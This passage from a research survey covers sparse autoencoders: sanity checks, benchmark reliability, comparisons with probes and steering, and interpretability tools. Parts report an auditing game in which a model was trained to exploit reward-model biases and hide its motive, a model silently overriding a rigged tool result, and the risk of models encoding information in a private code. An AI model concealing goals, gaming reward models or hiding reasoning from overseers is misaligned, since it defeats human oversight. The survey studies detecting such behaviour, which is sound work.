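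Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder directions. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are some of their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

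| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing (one latent) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-random decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

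The conclusion is fair, but these baselines learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The near-random decoder could therefore still learn a lot, and its encoder was unrestricted.

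The fully random parts are better controls, and compared with them the trained SAE is clearly better on everything except probing. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of those comparisons and at RAVEL in 20.

The narrow gap in probing may also reflect the limits of the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited SAEBench. In one check, it ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random choices. On single-latent probing, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.035 for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. The trained SAE beat the random decoder by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which helps, but a near-tie on a test this noisy is poor evidence that two SAEs are equally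 good.

TPP and SCR did worse in Chanin's other checks. When the tests removed 500 latents at a time, their scores fell as an SAE trained, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. When SCR removed many latents from these SAEs, its scores fell as their true quality rose. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

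The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even this test was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Many claims that one SAE design is better than another are based on differences this small.

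### The most frequent features come first

Artificial data with known features lets researchers check directly whether an SAE recovers them, instead of relying on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues made each 100-number activation by adding about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the right L0.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about two-thirds of the variance. TopK's success shows that the correct dictionary could be learned, but the other designs learned different ones.

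When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

The scaling of the data can also affect how well an SAE recovers the true features. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, stretched some directions of an artificial dataset up to 100 times as much as others. The average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.51. Undoing the stretch before training raised it to 0.91, without adding any information.

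Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts the bias towards frequent features. It assumes that a model builds every activation by adding a few "atomic" features from a long list. They prove that if the atomic features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for a single activation.

Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk each morning and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a second invented word meaning "without the sidewalk". Learning "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler.

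From this they derive the recovery principle. A dictionary too small for all the atoms will contain the most common ones, and a larger dictionary will contain those and more. An atom is guaranteed to appear if it is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to appear. SAEs did much better than this guarantee in the researchers' simulations.

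The principle also makes Paulo and Belrose's result less alarming. If a dictionary grows fourfold and the number of atoms doubles, the atoms' share of the dictionary halves. Two large SAEs could then have more features in common than two small ones, even though a lower percentage of their features match. The principle fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results too, since their stable latents fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones.

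But the proof assumes that the SAE uses the right number of active latents and gets close to the lowest possible error. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with equally common features, three of the four designs used the right number but still ended up far from the best solution.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so that a search engine, for example, can find texts with similar meanings. Using 90 million texts, they trained SAEs with 512 latents, 1,024 and so on up to 131,072, and checked three predictions:

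1. **Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.** Of the 4,096 directions in a medium-sized SAE, 73 percent for the Google model and 69 percent for the Nvidia model had a close match in all five larger SAEs.
2. **SAEs trained on different texts should share latents.** Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections, shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. Principal components usually had no matches at all and never more than 15 percent.
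3. **Large dictionaries should contain both broad features and the narrow ones beneath them.** On spelling, geography and biological species, average recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

The third prediction is surprising because it implies that a broad latent lost to splitting should eventually return. Latents for the letter "a" followed this pattern. In the SAE with 512 latents, a single latent fired on 88 to 100 percent of the examples beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent still fired on all the "ah" examples but on only 24 to 39 percent of the others, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" fired on at least 93 percent of the examples in each of the four groups, and each group also had its own latent.

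The number of active latents, as well as dictionary size, affected the results. Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 active latents per text in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in every SAE, the dip in the middle disappeared.

In the pets example, suppose a text is strongly about pets and only slightly about dogs, so its activation is (2, 1, 0). The combined pet-and-dog latent can get no closer than (1.5, 1.5, 0), while separate "pet" and "dog" latents can reconstruct the activation exactly if both are allowed to be active. Recovering the broad features therefore requires allowing more active latents on each text. Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had a cluster of similar latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and nearby places because its sparsity penalty was too strong.

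These results are the best evidence so far that larger dictionaries recover something real, and they contradict the common belief that larger dictionaries only produce finer divisions. They still leave two important gaps. The experiments can't show that a model computes with these atoms, because an embedding is the model's final output and nothing later in the model uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. The results could also partly reflect the texts rather than the model. Spelling and geography are properties of what people write, and Heap and colleagues showed how much of that structure survives in an untrained network.

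### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would combine these designs on the residual stream of one language model. Researchers would train SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, using five seeds at each of three sparsity levels, then repeat everything on a copy of the model with randomised weights. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train an SAE with 73,728 latents. At that rate, the 270 SAEs would take roughly 3,000 processor-hours, and probably less because most of them are smaller.

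The main measurement would be how many directions appear with every seed and in every larger dictionary. It has to be a count, not a percentage, for the reason given above. If larger dictionaries recover the model's own features, this count should keep rising with dictionary size in the trained model and stay far lower in the random copy. Broad latents that split in medium-sized dictionaries should also return in the large ones once the sparsity limit is loose enough.

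The model might still ignore recurring directions. The researchers would therefore write down what they expect to change when each one is removed, then remove it while the model runs. For comparison, they would do the same with directions that don't recur but are active as often and as strongly. They could also train a small language model on text containing invented concepts at known frequencies, and use linear probes to confirm that it had learned them. The recovery principle predicts the order in which these concepts should appear as the dictionary grows.

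If the count keeps rising and the predictions about removal come true, larger dictionaries are worth training, and the same measurements would show roughly how many more features each increase in size recovers. If the count levels off while the dictionary keeps growing, or if the random copy does nearly as well, most of the extra latents are divisions introduced by the SAE, not features of the model.

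## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

An SAE could fail that experiment and still be useful, because its latents might help people detect or change something in a model even if the model doesn't compute with them. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers already know what they are looking for.

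### Why a linear probe has a head start

Suppose a company wants to detect users who ask its model for help with something harmful. If it has examples labelled harmful or harmless, it can train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above some threshold, the probe classifies the request as harmful. Training adjusts the weights until the totals separate the two groups.

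An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, trained on latents. Researchers usually use only the few latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups.

The linear probe can use any direction in activation space, while the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose harm as the concept to detect. In a toy example, each activation has two numbers, one for violence and one for wanting instructions. A question about a medieval battle has the activation (1, 0), a request for a cake recipe has (0, 1), and a request for help with a bomb has (1, 1). A probe that adds the two numbers and sets its threshold at 1.5 picks out only the bomb request. If the SAE has one latent for each number, neither latent can do this alone, because the violence latent has the same value for the battle and the bomb, and the instructions latent has the same value for the cake and the bomb. The two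 latents together can do it, but if a concept has hundreds of components, even 20 latents may miss part of it.

An SAE calculates its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks and can help only by making the right pattern easier to find. Researchers had good reason to expect that help, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. If the harmful examples happen to be shorter, it may learn to detect short prompts. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to do this, so its advantage should be largest when examples are scarce or when new prompts differ from the old ones.

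### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this prediction in results from March 2025. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the harmful text. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words would fail this test.

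They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of familiar kinds. They did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had expected.

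One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker results was that they had never been trained on the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

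Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones, in which case choosing a few latents would not protect against them. They were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. This makes the result hard to interpret as a test of whether SAEs find real features, but it does show that a linear probe is the better starting point for anyone with a few thousand labelled examples of harmful prompts.

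### A hundred more datasets

Harmful intent could have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made the same comparison on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included identifying whether a sentence is grammatical, which sport an athlete plays and whether a headline appeared on a front page. Most of the results come from Gemma 2 9B, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

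The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier on validation data and uses whichever does best. They then added SAE probes to the choices, which should raise the practitioner's score on fresh test data if SAE probes are useful. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This can happen if an SAE probe sometimes looks best on the validation data but does worse on the test data than the classifier it replaced.

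The researchers expected SAEs to do better under four harder conditions:

- They cut the number of training examples, in some cases to two.
- They made one of the two answers rare, down to 5 percent of the examples.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.
- For eight datasets, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them.

SAE probes gave no average improvement under the first three conditions, and ordinary probes usually did better under the fourth.

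A label that describes a latent well in English may not hold in other languages. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent never fired on the French phrase. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent worked in several languages, but users can't assume that less famous latents will.

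Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Their probes used each latent's highest value across the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token. Kantamneni's team therefore tried the Anthropic method on 60 of its own datasets, and then improved the baseline too.

| What the SAE probe reads | What the ordinary probe reads | Share of datasets on which the SAE wins |
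|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

In the last row, the ordinary probe could learn which tokens in the prompt to attend to. The SAE's apparent advantage shrank by more than half once both methods could use the whole prompt.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs tended to vanish when the team tried harder to find a strong baseline. The team found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Positive results from studies with weak baselines therefore deserve some suspicion.

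Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Despite a year of improvements in reconstruction, the newer designs did only slightly better at probing, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Making a model talk about something

Each SAE latent already has a direction and often a label, so a researcher could in principle find the latent labelled "baseball" and steer with it immediately, without collecting the labelled examples that a linear probe needs for every concept. Researchers largely didn't know whether this works as well as other ways of controlling a model until Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a large benchmark for it in *AxBench*.

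They took 500 concepts at a time from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the dictionary contained a latent for every concept by construction. Each method then had to make Gemma 2 2B or 9B work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

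score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that can only talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question, scores zero. This is a sensible way to score steering because pushing hard enough along almost any direction changes a model's output and often ruins it.

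Prompting won. Another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and this worked better than anything that touched the activations. Fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive, and they even did worse than one of the simplest possible steering methods, the difference in means:

**w** = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The same direction also beat SAEs at detecting the concept. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, which another language model helped to write. At their stated price of less than $0.00006 an example, the data for one concept cost under a cent.

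AxBench also introduced ReFT-r1, a method that learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. It was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. This suggests that single directions can steer well, and that the SAE's directions were either the wrong ones or mislabeled.

### Choosing better latents

Later work supports the second explanation. The labels in AxBench mostly describe the text on which a latent is active, but a latent can be active on text about baseball without making the model write about baseball. In 2025, Arad and colleagues proposed an "output score" that estimates how well a latent will steer, so that researchers could discard those that steer poorly.

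In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined this score with a new way of labelling latents. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted which posts had the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

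On AxBench's scoring, the chosen latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball, but prompting isn't always an option. A developer can't reliably remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested by asking it not to be suspicious, and AxBench doesn't include tasks of that kind.

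The reply suggests that AxBench's verdict was too harsh, but it changes the task as well as the method. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and required a direction for each. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which the SAE had an especially good latent, which favors the SAE. Their method also needs tagged posts, which a researcher could use to calculate a difference in means without training an SAE.

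Selecting latents by what they do is clearly a good idea, but it is difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic described two latents from a cross-layer transcoder that both fired on the word "green" and made similar words more likely. When researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second latent fed into later latents about numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the code for green.

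The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which of several similar latents would change an answer. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random rankings would average 0.5. Given only the usual examples of text that activates each latent, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. When it was also given the latents' connections and the output words each latent promotes, it scored 0.355. This preliminary test covered ten groups of latents, but it suggests that the usual labels barely help predict which of several similar latents will change an answer.

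### Predicting a mistake without causing it

A latent can also predict a model's errors very well but work poorly as a way to control the model. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents associated with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

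Classifiers using up to 1,000 latents distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. But many of these latents responded to superficial details, such as the wording of the prompt or whether the correct option was labelled A. The researchers filtered these out and chose 55 others whose directions seemed likely to affect the choice between the right answer and the strongest wrong one.

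The researchers changed one latent at a time on the question or the answer options. This corrected 0.189 percent of the cases where the model had been wrong, compared with 0.058 percent for randomly chosen active latents. The difference is probably real but far too small to be useful. In more than 41,000 interventions, the chosen latents turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt.

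The researchers also adapted another group's method for choosing latents that predict errors. The latents it chose scored 0.775, but random sets of active latents scored 0.761, so information about errors seems to be spread widely through the dictionary. Almost all the chosen latents failed the researchers' test for superficial cues.

These experiments used small models and didn't compare SAE latents with other kinds of directions, such as linear probes, which might do no better at correcting mistakes. The audit is useful as a warning about papers that find a latent associated with hallucination or dishonesty and then describe it as the cause. Nourbakhsh and colleagues had a predictive signal, a careful filter and a plausible causal explanation for each latent, but the model's answers still hardly changed.

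### Noticing what nobody was looking for

All these tests start with a known concept. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts without labelled examples, and a person can check which of them differ between two sets of text.

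The DeepMind team used an SAE to find a flaw in its own data. When its researchers looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe trained on these prompts could have learned to use question marks to classify a prompt as harmless. Smith and colleagues fixed this and other formatting differences before they ran their comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAE on the data that the SAE had helped to clean.

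They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues found a way to make similar discoveries with probes. One of their tasks was to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A latent that did well on this task responded mostly to full stops, and they found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

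Something similar happened with CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often contradicted the labels, and when the researchers read the sentences, they found that the latent was usually right. A vote by three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. An ordinary probe also identified many of the same mistakes. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, presumably because only the probe had been trained on the faulty labels.

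These cases support a modest version of the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery. SAEs made the problems easy to notice, though a careful person with a probe could have found most of them. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an SAE has a practical advantage when labels for its latents are already online. An SAE can also show several patterns separately, whereas a probe combines them into one score. But all these discoveries were about datasets, and AI safety researchers usually want to discover things about models.

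### The hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret motive and challenging others to find it. The DeepMind team praised this hidden-goal experiment but cautioned that a clever search of the training data could reveal the answer.

The training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an investigator has to discover that the model has learned about the biases in reward models and is exploiting them, not just notice that it adds chocolate to recipes.

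SAEs seemed to do well in the early versions of the game. But when Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE only if its training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A real investigation may not have such text to find, because a bad motive could come from very rare documents or from no particular document.

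### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one copy of a language model describes an activation and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description. The activation replaces a token in the first copy's prompt, and that copy writes a few short paragraphs about it. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation with little error.

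Without preparation, the first copy writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. After this step, the NLA explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

The two copies could in theory develop a private code, in which descriptions look like English but carry their information in, say, the choice of synonyms. The researchers checked this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

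The descriptions still contain many false details. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA may describe the subject correctly but name a source that isn't in the text. Claims about themes are right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Researchers can check these claims by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way.

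NLAs have nonetheless led to discoveries that researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning that the user's first language was Russian, even before any plausible hint of this appeared in the message. The team therefore looked for training examples with a prompt translated into English and an answer left in the original language, and found them.

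In another case, researchers rigged Claude's code-running tool to return 492 for a sum. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from sparse latents supported this, since a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result. The researchers used the NLA to form the hypothesis and the latents to test it, which may be better than choosing one method.

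### How the tools compared

For the hidden-objective game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the team trained an NLA and an SAE on ordinary text without the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the investigator, with different combinations of tools. When it couldn't see the training data, it found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

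SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits (one latent was for chocolate in recipes, for example) but not the idea that connected those habits. The NLA's output often included an explicit statement of that idea, and sometimes the name of the Oxford study.

This is the most direct comparison so far on the kind of task that is supposed to suit SAEs, and they lost. Several details limit what it proves:

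- The NLA began as a copy of the model with the secret motive, so it may already have known about the study. An SAE starts from random numbers and has to learn everything from its training text.
- The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had found that the old rules undervalued it, but the change could favour NLAs.
- NLAs trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive, and someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
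- Investigators who could search only the data from the first stage of training did well by searching for "reward model" or something similar, and NLAs gave them no further benefit.

The game also uses just one artificial model, and even the best investigators without access to the training data failed about six times out of seven. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs helped investigators discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves.

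The strongest remaining argument for SAEs here is that they need less compute than NLAs. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. An SAE needs only a few matrix calculations per activation, so it could search millions of conversations for something odd, and the NLA could then describe the few that matter.

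### The pattern across 138 studies

Individual comparisons can be unrepresentative, and most of those above used Gemma models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies from a literature search that ended in October 2026. They don't rank the methods, because the studies differ too much in their models, data and aims, but their practical advice fits the results so far. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept is known, and trying ordinary steering directions before training an SAE when the aim is to control a model's output. An SAE makes more sense when the same set of latents can help answer many questions, or when the aim is discovery.

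Their review also shows why published results seem to conflict. Some studies that reported good results for SAEs in classification compared them with probes that read only the last token, the weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues had identified. Other methods had extra information. One method for repairing wrong answers used the correct answer to decide how to change the latents, which shows that a repair is possible but not that the method could find it without the answer. Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

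Some of the negative results have the same problem. One benchmark tested whether steering could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated from the ordinary activations and 42.3 when calculated from SAE latents. But the two methods used different layers, partly because SAEs were available for only some of them, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from the SAE.

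Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these causes. Researchers would test several dictionaries using the same rules for choosing latents and deciding when to intervene. They would give ordinary probes and steering directions the same labels and the same amount of tuning, and they would measure damage to the model's other abilities as well as success on the task. For detection, this would probably confirm what results on the 113 datasets suggest. The outcome for steering is harder to predict because better selection has helped SAEs so much.

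Testing discovery requires a different experiment, the one most likely to favour SAEs. Researchers could train several models with different hidden flaws, some of which leave no obvious trace in the training data, then give identical AI investigators the same budget and one tool each. The tools should include an SAE, an NLA, conversation with the model, and the model's own neurons, which need no extra training and have already helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Researchers would score each tool by counting confirmed discoveries and subtracting time lost to false leads.

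The budget would have to include each tool's training cost, divided by the number of investigations that use it. For example, an SAE that costs $10,000 to train would add $10 to the cost of each investigation if a thousand investigations used it. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the claim that SAEs are good for discovery still rests mostly on examples.

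## Who can contribute, and what they need

In June 2024, Anthropic called engineering one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability research. Its team at the time had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. It preferred generalists who could move between building data pipelines, running machine-learning experiments and making code faster on graphics processors. Existing members had come from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering.

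Strad, a recent graduate who wrote up a discussion among the team's researchers, reports that they valued breadth because their methods kept changing. They also had to judge which code to write quickly and throw away, and which to build properly. The shuffling system that eventually took days was a quick solution they had kept too long.

### What employers advertise for

Most of the duties in Anthropic's April 2024 job notice for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* concerned infrastructure for the whole team. The engineer would make the computing cluster more reliable for large jobs, increase its throughput and improve the programming tools, but would also design and run experiments. The post was open again in January 2026, along with one for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. Anthropic had no management posts in interpretability at the time, and encouraged anyone interested in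 one to apply for a non-management post.

By August 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a new infrastructure effort within the team. The 2024 notice was mainly about speed and reliability, but the new engineer would give researchers secure, private access to frontier models, the company's most capable, without slowing them down. This is hard because interpretability researchers need to read and alter almost anything inside a model, while the company has to protect the model's weights from theft.

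The team had also changed how it described itself. In January it said it was working to reverse-engineer models because it considered mechanistic understanding the most robust route to safety. In August it also mentioned applying its best techniques to keep frontier AI safe. That fits the change of priorities Lindsey described in December, though the wording of a job notice is weak evidence by itself.

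Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, which was on a job board in July 2026, lists language model interpretability among five hiring priorities. The company offered applicants research scientist or software engineer posts, depending on their background. When it set up a team to apply interpretability to models in production, its ideal candidate had experience in machine-learning engineering and some hands-on experience in interpretability research.

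In May 2026, Goodfire said its staff included founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers who had built large machine-learning systems. It may not require similar experience of everyone it hires. Goodfire has also announced a fellowship programme for interpretability research.

All three employers want engineers. Their job notices are good evidence about how to get hired, but they don't settle whether engineering limits the field. A company that has decided to study its largest models will need people who can run large experiments, whether or not those experiments answer the most important questions.

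### What outsiders no longer have to build

In 2023, anyone who wanted to study a language model with an SAE usually had to train one first. Since then, several groups have published trained SAEs that anyone can download. Training Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a student can now load one of its SAEs in a few minutes.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a newer collection from the Chinese company Alibaba and review the earlier ones. The main collections are:

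| Collection | Language models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Every layer of the two smaller models, some of the largest |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion | Every layer, with transcoders as well as SAEs |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 family | Every layer |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | Every layer of the two smaller models, layers 0 to 8 of the largest |

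The last row needs a qualification, because in June 2026 He and colleagues called their collection a public release but promised the code and weights only "in the coming months". Anyone planning a project around a new dictionary should check that the files are available.

He and colleagues trained their SAEs on 14 data-centre graphics processors. They chose models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, which are more useful for studying behaviour such as refusing a request. In one experiment they gave the model a single example in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant refuses. They recorded which latents were active on the words of the refusal, how often and how strongly, and used these measurements to choose latents for steering. Steering with some of them made the models refuse more.

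Finding a useful direction this way takes few resources, but the test was easy to pass. It counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the answer went on to give the hacking instructions. The experiment also aimed to make the model refuse harmless requests, so it measured control over the model, not an improvement in its safety.

Outsiders can also use shared software. SAELens is an open-source library for loading, training and analysing SAEs. Neuronpedia is a website that shows the passages that activate each latent, much like the pages Anthropic's engineers built for their own team. It hosts the GPT-2 small transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski describe in *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models*, among many others. Visitors can search the labels, steer a model in the browser, draw attribution graphs and download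 the data.

Tracing circuits used to require several separate tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), from the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic, combined the main steps in one library, *circuit-tracer*, so the same code can find a circuit, display it and test it on the model. People can also repeat circuit tracing from scratch on a small model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, while OpenAI used 400 times as many for its largest SAE on GPT-4.

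Someone who downloads a dictionary accepts its makers' choices of layers, training text, number of latents and how many can be active at once. If a concept has no good latent, the user can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it. Changing the training text, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they trained their SAEs further on chats, takes more time and compute than a download.

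Free SAEs also influence what the field knows. Many comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods use Gemma 2, for which hundreds of SAEs are available. Others can easily check results on these models, but the results may not hold for models with fewer SAEs.

### A week's project on one processor

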